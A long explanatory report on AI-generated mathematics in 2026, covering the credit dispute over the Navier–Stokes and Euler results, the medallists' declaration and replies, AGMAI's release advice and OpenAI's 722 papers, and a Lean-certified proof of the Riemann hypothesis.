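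Buckmaster suspected this when he heard the word "forced". Almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing a smooth force, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose that route within days. This evidence seems weaker than he thought. The official problem includes the forced versions, and OpenAI says it gave each version to separate groups of agents. The Madrid papers were also public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's paper cites this work, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof's strategy as closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

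OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem, without any outside force. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said their method was totally different from the pair's, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. One would expect this pattern if both teams had read the same papers, although it doesn't rule out a leak.

The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck had written to Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. By OpenAI's own account, staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups, which supports Buckmaster on the amount of steering. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. Even if he is right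 about that, he may have given a misleading impression of how the proof came about.

The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof took 88 hours. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, and Live Science reported OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

### The calls and the Codex drafts

No independent party has checked either side's account of the private talks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out Bubeck's version. In his first message to Alpöge, shown in a screenshot he has confirmed is genuine, Bubeck offered the pair "all the academic accolades". He then thought they had solved Navier–Stokes. He says that when he learned on the call that they had solved Euler, the two sides discussed other options, including a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as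 lead author.

Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never asked for this on Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author on OpenAI's. The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Buckmaster doesn't specify which paper Bubeck meant, and both men describe a plan for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. The offer was strange in any case, because Buckmaster would have had to answer for a proof he had not seen.

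They also agree that Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career. Buckmaster had said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. Bubeck says he was reacting to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He has apologised for the remark and says he withdrew it immediately.

The most consequential question is whether OpenAI's model learned from the drafts that the pair had put into Codex. Buckmaster says he doesn't know and accuses nobody. On September 8 OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI was much firmer a day later. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company as calling it "impossible"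 for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system in any way.

Two months is long enough to cover the August breakthrough. But the second statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or anything older, or explain why OpenAI had been less certain the day before. The Next Web lists what would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs. Until OpenAI publishes such information, outsiders must rely on its word. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

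Credit for the mathematics is less disputed. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and does not intend to claim the million-dollar Navier–Stokes prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work themselves.

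### Lean as a time stamp

In his email of September 3, Buckmaster told OpenAI that he and Alpöge had decided not to rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint. Four days later they released results in roughly that form. Buckmaster apologised for the papers and described the one on the Euler equations as "AI slop". They held back a fourth result, a singularity for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because Lean had not finished checking it. It also lacked a presentable paper, but they had released the Euler result without one.

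*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a long-running blog about theoretical computer science, describes the use of Lean as a "time-stamp", where authors claim a theorem as soon as Lean accepts the proof and explain it properly later. Mathematicians have traditionally claimed priority with a preprint. Its date establishes priority only if the proof is right, which readers may take months to decide. A Lean file settles that question almost immediately. But other specialists can learn the new idea from a preprint on the day they read it, which few people could do from a long machine-written Lean file.

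There is also no public record of when a check succeeded unless someone publishes the files. Outsiders have only Buckmaster's word that Lean accepted the Euler proof on August 22, and only OpenAI's word that its own check ended on September 6. Mathematicians could establish the date by posting an encrypted Lean file, as First Proof's organisers did with their answers. If colleagues accepted this as proof of priority, Alpöge and Buckmaster could have secured their claim in August and still spent weeks on the paper.

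Given the incentives Harlev described, authors who already have the credit may never write the readable version. More encouragingly, when the pair later solved the unforced Euler problem with Matei Coiculescu in November, the three published what Tao calls a human-readable proof along with the Lean files.

For a short time, OpenAI had published neither form of evidence. The Next Web noted that the company had described its proof on a press call before publishing it, while anyone could already check the pair's Lean files.

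### What the medallists argued

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces it in full. "Misalignment" is a term from AI safety for a system that pursues a different goal from the one people intended. The medallists apply the term to the AI companies because they consider the companies' push to solve famous problems as benchmarks harmful to mathematics. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by September 16.

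The medallists argue that solving famous problems used to be a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight", which they regard as the primary goal. A solution was a reliable sign that someone had found a new method, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until it could go into a textbook. A company that wants only the solution can get it without the understanding, and the medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

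Tao (2026) had made this argument about Navier–Stokes itself on September 3, while the problem was still open. He wrote that engineers and forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and can't do, so an answer would not radically change their work. He thought most of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop to solve it, and he feared a mainly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

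The November results count somewhat against this fear. Within eleven weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster had gone beyond it by removing the outside force. But they too used AI heavily, and Tao listed the results in order of how well people had digested them, with Navier–Stokes below Euler. The field has kept producing theorems, as the medallists expected, but they were worried about whether people would understand those theorems.

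The declaration also concerns students. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills, and this takes time and conversation. If a model can solve the problem overnight, the student may lose the reason to attempt it, even though the attempt would teach them just as much.

The medallists' complaint about credit is easier to check against events. They say companies often announce solutions in a rush, with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. OpenAI's August release partly fits this description, as does the pair's September release, which Buckmaster blamed on outside pressure. The medallists add that ideas from AI would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and pass them on.

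The signatories expect other creative and scientific professions to face the same trouble, but they accept that AI could also speed up real understanding. They hold the people who control the technology largely responsible for which of these happens. They ask for nothing specific, which is a weakness in a document that calls the matter urgent. Tao regretted that they had no time for the kind of consultation that produced the Leiden Declaration. Howlett pointed out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before he signed.

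### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had praised OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, and those differences grow by 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He did not find a proof, but he later understood such sequences much better than he would have from a lesson alone.

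Gowers objects to the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others want to understand in order to solve problems. He is nearer the second group, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

His objection is fair to the declaration's wording, but it may make the crisis look worse. When a model finds a proof, mathematicians who mainly want to understand can still study it, but those who mainly want to solve problems have one fewer to solve.

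Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply is one of two in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, as they moved from geometric constructions to algebra and then to computer-assisted proofs. They already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can absorb in full. He thinks formally verified machine proofs would extend this practice, and that finding out a celebrated problem is easy for a machine would also be a discovery.

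Nguyen compares the change to navigation, where finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge and GPS now does it for people with no expertise. The comparison works for problems whose answers people need, but Navier–Stokes is a poor example if Tao is right about its applications. The classification also differs from a machine proof because each part of it was understood by at least one person at some point. Nguyen argues more convincingly that mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand, so they could choose which machine proofs are worth the effort of understanding.

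M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters most. He isn't surprised that companies have commercial goals, but finds it odd that a profession that has long rewarded people for publishing many papers should blame machines for producing results efficiently. He thinks 25 medallists could have used their influence to change those rewards. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes such a change in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the sort of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

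The harshest reply came from Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years. The medallists had written that their profession nurtures its students and ideas with great care. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, tests this on people whose work bears on Navier–Stokes or nearby subjects:

- Juliusz Schauder could not get a university post because of antisemitism. He asked mathematicians abroad for help after the Nazis came to power, many declined, and the Germans murdered him.
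- Olga Ladyzhenskaya solved the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes problem in 1958. The Fields committee shortlisted her that year and chose two men.
- Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard from potential employers that "people did not hire women".
- Cathleen Morawetz raised the shortage of women before a governing body of the American Mathematical Society. Saunders Mac Lane replied that mathematics is a very difficult subject.

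Pachter's examples undermine the medallists' picture of a community that passed on its ideas well until AI arrived, but not their case about the companies, which he agrees with. The Ladyzhenskaya example is less clear than the others because most shortlisted people don't win, though Pachter cites records showing that the committee did not decide on merit alone.

### What to do with a rumour

None of these replies deals with the conduct that started the dispute. Nobody owns a famous open problem, and the Clay Institute had invited everyone to try this one since 2000. OpenAI says it knew only that somebody had supposedly solved it, but even that is valuable information. A commenter on Computational Complexity argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems can be solved with the tools one has. A rumour of a solution supplies much of that knowledge, and it gave OpenAI reason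 to think that spending several million dollars on computing for this problem might produce a result.

A human rival who heard the same rumour would probably have needed months to catch up, so authors could take a few weeks to write a readable paper. OpenAI took 88 hours to make up the pair's head start of most of a year, using a model that the pair could not use themselves. This lack of access also troubled the European Mathematical Society.

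Buckmaster could have avoided a race only by telling a competitor what he was about to publish. He emailed to correct the rumour and gave no details of the result. In the reply he quotes, the OpenAI mathematician says that details would help "to avoid competing" and offers computing resources. By OpenAI's own timeline, its agents had already been working for two days. The mathematician doesn't mention this in the quoted reply, and may not have known it.

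A company in OpenAI's position could contact the other researchers before it starts, when they can still say how long they need. OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster after it had finished. It offered to let them publish first, but by Buckmaster's account it would have published its Navier–Stokes result one day after their Euler result. A delay of several weeks would have done the public little harm if the answer has few direct applications. It would have been riskier for OpenAI, because another company might have announced a solution in the meantime. The two sides also had no neutral body to consult, since the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence formed only afterwards.

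Without an agreed rule, researchers can protect themselves only by sharing less about their work. One reader of the same blog urged colleagues to immediately stop giving their ideas to proprietary models. That is fairly easy for someone who can do without the models. Keeping quiet around other mathematicians is harder, because people also get help with proofs in the talks and private discussions where rumours start.

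## OpenAI's release of 722 papers and the advice it had been given

OpenAI also tried the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on thousands of other open problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of September 21, 2026, the model had been in training since August 28 and had resolved more than 100 of them, across most areas of mathematics. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI did not list the problems, so a specialist could have been spending months on one that the model had already resolved.

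### Nine advisers

The same day, nine mathematicians introduced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names them as François Charles (École normale supérieure, Paris), Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study), Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge), Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London), Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley), Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford), Ravi Vakil (Stanford) and Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard). OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group and invited the others to join. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its results.

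The members are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the Institute provides their legal and technical support and that, apart from a duty of confidentiality, nothing they have signed limits what they say in public. Some members have links with the industry. Gowers has had early and free access to OpenAI's models, and Srivastava helped to run First Proof's June round, which accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. These links don't seem to have softened the advice, in which the group first asks the labs to stop what they are doing.

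Hairer says the group began with OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' declaration. He had signed the declaration, which called on companies to help address the problems it described, and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of those companies asked for advice. He also expected a refusal to let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. He accepts that the labs can ignore the group and will try to use whatever it says to their advantage.

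Jérôme Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. OpenAI does employ research mathematicians, including Sellke and Sawhney, so its earlier lapses were probably not due to ignorance of the customs. Advice that a company pays for usually stays private, whereas AGMAI publishes its recommendations, so anyone can compare a release with them.

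### The advice of September 29

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the people who replied probably had stronger views than most mathematicians, so this is weaker support than readers might assume from the number of replies.

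The document opens with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that AGMAI fears "a two-tier system" in which the labs get ahead of everyone else. The rest of the document is advice for labs that continue anyway.

AGMAI's advice to labs depends on whether anybody understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to follow the traditional route of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks. Most of the advice is for papers that nobody understands yet.

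For these papers, the lab should search the literature for related ideas and cite the work that introduced them, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that models may not meet the standard expected of mathematicians, but expects the labs to do as well as their models allow before anyone else has to read the result.

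The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier that others can cite and a record of any later changes, and readers should ideally be able to comment. For every result, the lab should publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost. AGMAI also encourages labs to release the model's unedited output.

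Labs should formalize proofs as far as possible and include a challenge file for comparator. If a full formalization would take too long, they should state clearly how much of the paper they have formalized.

A lab that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. Comparable difficulty matters because a success rate depends heavily on the mix of problems. A lab could raise its rate by including easy problems, or lower it by trying a few hundred hopeless ones.

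Finally, AGMAI holds labs responsible for making sure that people come to understand the results, and wants the labs to pay for some of this work. It says that existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the labs or AGMAI itself, should choose who gets the money, because they already have procedures for awarding grants.

Some of this advice is hard to reconcile. AGMAI wants labs to release significant results as soon as possible, but a proper literature search for hundreds of papers takes time. AGMAI lets labs put speed ahead of formalization if they disclose what is missing, but it makes no such exception for the literature search.

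### What OpenAI published

On October 6, a week after AGMAI published its advice, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems or families of problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Constantin reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes a month earlier.

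Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI presents 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. Many of these solutions were important. Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked through the group theory results and found almost all the field's major open problems among them.

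The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich wrote that the proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". OpenAI did not follow its standard procedure for this result and one other, so this one may have taken much more than three hours of computing.

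OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice. The table compares what the group asked for with what the company did.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised to improve citations in future releases |
| Write conventional, readable papers | Uneven quality, with a promise to improve |
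| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
| Provide citable identifiers and record changes | A citation block for each paper, with earlier versions kept public |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summarize the chain of thought for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
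| Give the time and estimated cost of each result | Estimates in ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
| Formalize as far as possible | Lean code for about 42 per cent of the papers |
| Explain the choice of problems and count comparable failures | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Fund human understanding through outside institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

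The missing prompts are the hardest omission to excuse. A literature search for 722 papers would be a huge job, but if nearly every paper came from a single prompt, OpenAI could have published the prompts with very little effort. The prompts would show how much help the model had, such as whether someone suggested a method or told it which answer to expect. Leech and colleagues also object to the name "reasoning traces" for the ten summaries, which are compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

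OpenAI had a better excuse for not using a neutral repository. arXiv was the obvious choice, but under its new limit of two papers a month, OpenAI would have needed 30 years to post all 722 under its own name. Unless arXiv made an exception, OpenAI would have had to find another host that could take hundreds of papers at a week's notice.

OpenAI disclosed a total of 4,000 attempts, an improvement on May and August, when it did not say how many problems it had tried. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen problems on OpenAI's list from his field, complained two days after the release that the company had not shared its failure rate or how it selected problems. His first complaint seems too harsh, since readers can work out from the total that the model produced a result for about 9 per cent of the problems, but his second is fair. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier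 announced a success rate of 45 per cent. The model may have faced much harder problems this time, but nobody can tell without knowing how OpenAI chose each set.

A list of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve would be more useful to mathematicians than the total. A supervisor could use it to find a student a problem that OpenAI had not already solved.

### Errors in the papers

By October 8, OpenAI had removed three papers because of a sign error. By October 10, it had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. None of the three removed papers had Lean code. A proof assistant would have caught the error in a complete formalization, but a referee who reads closely only the parts that seem difficult could easily miss it.

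Only three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, but hardly anyone had read them, so the number of wrong papers was still largely unknown. Wilton expected checking the results he cares about to take months. In the same week, First Proof's referees found serious faults in three of ten proofs by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time. The internal model is stronger, and OpenAI published only its successes, so the error rate among the 722 papers should be lower. Even so, further withdrawals among the papers without Lean code would not be surprising.

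A mistake in one of these papers can also affect others. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can, but the same question for fractions was still open. OpenAI's 62-page answer depends on two other papers from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. A referee would have to check all three.

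### How many papers have a Lean proof

Published figures for the Lean coverage differ. Kevin Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40 per cent if each belonged to a different paper. OpenAI's own, more exact count is 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge. The 719 are presumably the original 722 minus the three withdrawn papers. The number of formalizations should rise, because OpenAI plans to add more as it obtains them.

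A paper can have Lean code without having a formal proof of its main theorem. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 Lean developments do not even state the theorem. If he is right, about 252 do state it, which is 35 per cent of the original release.

His example is paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The paper presents a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". The repository includes a comparator challenge file, as AGMAI recommended, but that file also states only the corollary. A reader who ran comparator successfully would confirm the corollary and could easily think that the computer had checked the whole conjecture.

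Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed this code proved the main theorems. He suspects that the company published before some formalizations were complete and included whatever code it had. That would fit AGMAI's advice to put speed first, but only if each paper made clear what its Lean code left out. If Signal Desk's report is correct, OpenAI described 300 "top-line results" as formalized, which is hard to reconcile with Buzzard's findings.

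The zeta function result is much easier to trust. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically applied his four tests for AI-written Lean code to the rest of the release, though he had no reason to think any of it would fail.

### A company as author

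Every paper in the release names "OpenAI" as its only author. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, calls this highly unusual and clearly intentional, since keeping staff anonymous leaves all the attention on the company's product. Wilton takes the missing names to imply that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour.

COPE's objections to an AI author don't apply to a company, because a company is a legal person and can take responsibility for a paper. OpenAI has acted as a responsible author would, by withdrawing papers and promising to quickly fix any problems in the results that lack a formal version.

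AGMAI describes a stricter norm, under which authors should also understand the argument and have verified it themselves. A company can do this only through its employees. If an employee understands a paper, that person can sign it, and AGMAI's advice would be to send it to a journal and give talks on it. If nobody understands it, adding an employee's name would falsely assure readers that someone does, so "OpenAI" is probably the most honest byline.

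Listing what people did, as contributors to the Erdős problems website do, would be more informative. Someone chose each problem and wrote the prompt. Someone also edited the zeta function paper for readability, but the author line doesn't show this. The person who wrote a prompt need not be an author, but naming them would at least give readers someone to ask about the proof.

Wilton also objects that OpenAI doesn't submit its results to journals, which he thinks makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest them. AGMAI asks for journal submission only when a person understands the paper, and journals would struggle to handle the rest. Refereeing all 722 papers would take about 6,500 hours, even at the eight to ten hours an ordinary paper takes. The real figure would probably be much higher, because the papers are difficult and some are very long, such as the 199-page zeta function paper.

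### The request to stop

OpenAI did not accept AGMAI's opening request. It says it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release this model responsibly. It also wants the results to advance human knowledge.

There is already some evidence of further progress. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta function result has led to follow-up work, and four other papers in the release cite it. The mathematician Roman Sauer likes to replace one kind of geometric space with another from a different field. He was stunned to find this trick, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He concluded that mathematicians must "radically expand" their idea of what they do rather than retreat to whatever still seems uniquely human.

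The argument about evaluation is less convincing. A company has good reason to test a model on hard problems before releasing it, and open problems are useful for this because their answers can't have leaked. But OpenAI could have learned a great deal from a few hundred problems, and it doesn't explain why it needed to try 4,000, including many that specialists had built their research around.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day. AHM (2026) argues that mathematicians did not ask for this work, and that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice. It calls publishing more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

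AHM is right that OpenAI rejected the request that AGMAI emphasized most. But AGMAI also advised labs to release significant results as soon as possible. By October, OpenAI had already tested the model, so it could only publish the results or keep them secret, and secrecy would have left other mathematicians working on problems that OpenAI had already solved. AHM's objection is therefore stronger against the testing than against the release. AHM also goes too far in denying that the release advances mathematics, at least for results with a sound Lean proof that other people are already using.

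Wilton makes a better case for the harm. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and use to set long-term goals and measure progress. OpenAI solved so many at once that it used up much of this resource before the people who depended on it could prepare. Slower testing might have prevented that, but better citations or more Lean proofs would not have.

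## The Riemann hypothesis: a certified proof that nobody has yet read

On November 20, 2026, six weeks after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he didn't post because he thought it was too unreadable. By the next day the developers of Lean and Mathlib had certified the proof, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

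### The zeros of the zeta function

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on without end. At s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Euler found that he could get the same value from the primes alone, by multiplying 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ), 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ), 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) and so on. This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way (Dunn 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*).

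In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers a + bi, where a is the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with real parts between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's most celebrated result of October had ruled out only zeros with real parts above 7/8.

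The zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes below x grows hardly any faster than the square root of x. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true. Those results now hold without that assumption.

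### A day of checking

Mathlib already contained a short formal statement of the hypothesis: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, while Lean requires every function to have a value for every input.

Loeffler and Stoll described this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody can have adjusted it to suit his proof. Their project also used the same definitions to prove a classic theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

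Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. The table follows Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as it stood on the evening of the release.

| Check | Result | Finished on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (Lean files) | No errors | 16:43 |
| Recheck every module with Lean's own kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
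| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with a challenge file, using con-leche | All five match | 21:19 |
| Check every module with lean4lean | All accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit | About 21:55 |
| Full comparator run, and Lean's own kernel on the exported proof | Still running | |

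The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick that Trail of Bits had published in September.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a Claude model helped to test a proof that Claude had helped to write. Nobody has to trust the agent's report of the results, because the kernels produced them and Sutherland published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint so that others could repeat the checks. Con-leche can check the 61.6-gigabyte file in under four minutes on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads, without running any of Alpöge's code.

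Dozens of other people compiled the library themselves and got the same exported file. This matters because the kernels checked the export, and if one person's computer had produced a different file, a kernel could have approved something other than the published proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a build in a sandbox with no network access also produced an identical export.

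Maier points out that some of the code skips the checks Lean usually runs before the kernel checks a proof. July's soundness bug needed a similar shortcut, so there was good reason to run several kernels on this proof, and none rejected it. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer one.

### What the communities certified

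On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declaring "full confidence" in the proof and certifying that it meets all four of Buzzard's criteria for AI-written Lean code. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, using a challenge file that the communities had written themselves.

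The communities list Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this run still had no result on the morning of November 22. The communities may have meant the module-by-module check, which was complete. In any case, by then someone had combined Alpöge's theorem with an earlier formalization to prove Robin's inequality, and the combination had passed a full comparator run, which had to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as well.

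According to Robin's inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. (The divisors of 12, for instance, add up to 28.) Mathematicians already knew that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Whoever combined the two proofs only needed to understand the statement of Alpöge's theorem, and mathematicians will probably use his result the same way for some time.

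The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's library has four further theorems, which Con-leche also accepted. One makes the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 3 (3, 13, 23, 43 and so on). Many people call this version the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but others use that name for a claim about much broader families of functions. Alpöge has proved the Dirichlet version and expects to extend the method with more time.

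### How much people understand

Experts understood little of Alpöge's four-page note. One told Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean files were the only reason to take it seriously. Without those files, number theorists would probably have ignored the note, as they do most of the claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that appear every year.

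It starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To bound the number of points on a curve, he constructed a nonzero polynomial that is zero many times at each point, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at 2. Such a polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. If it is zero 100 times at every point, the number of points is at most the degree divided by 100.

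Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating one through a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand.

Other people soon began to map the Lean files. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by a group reading the proof, divides the argument into three steps:

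1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to x and subtract their expected values. Show that a combination of them never rises much above √x anywhere in certain windows. Each window runs from some number Y to Y^1.5, for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such windows arbitrarily far out.
2. Show that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would contradict this limit.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function, whose zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of 1/2. With none on the right, there can be none on the left.

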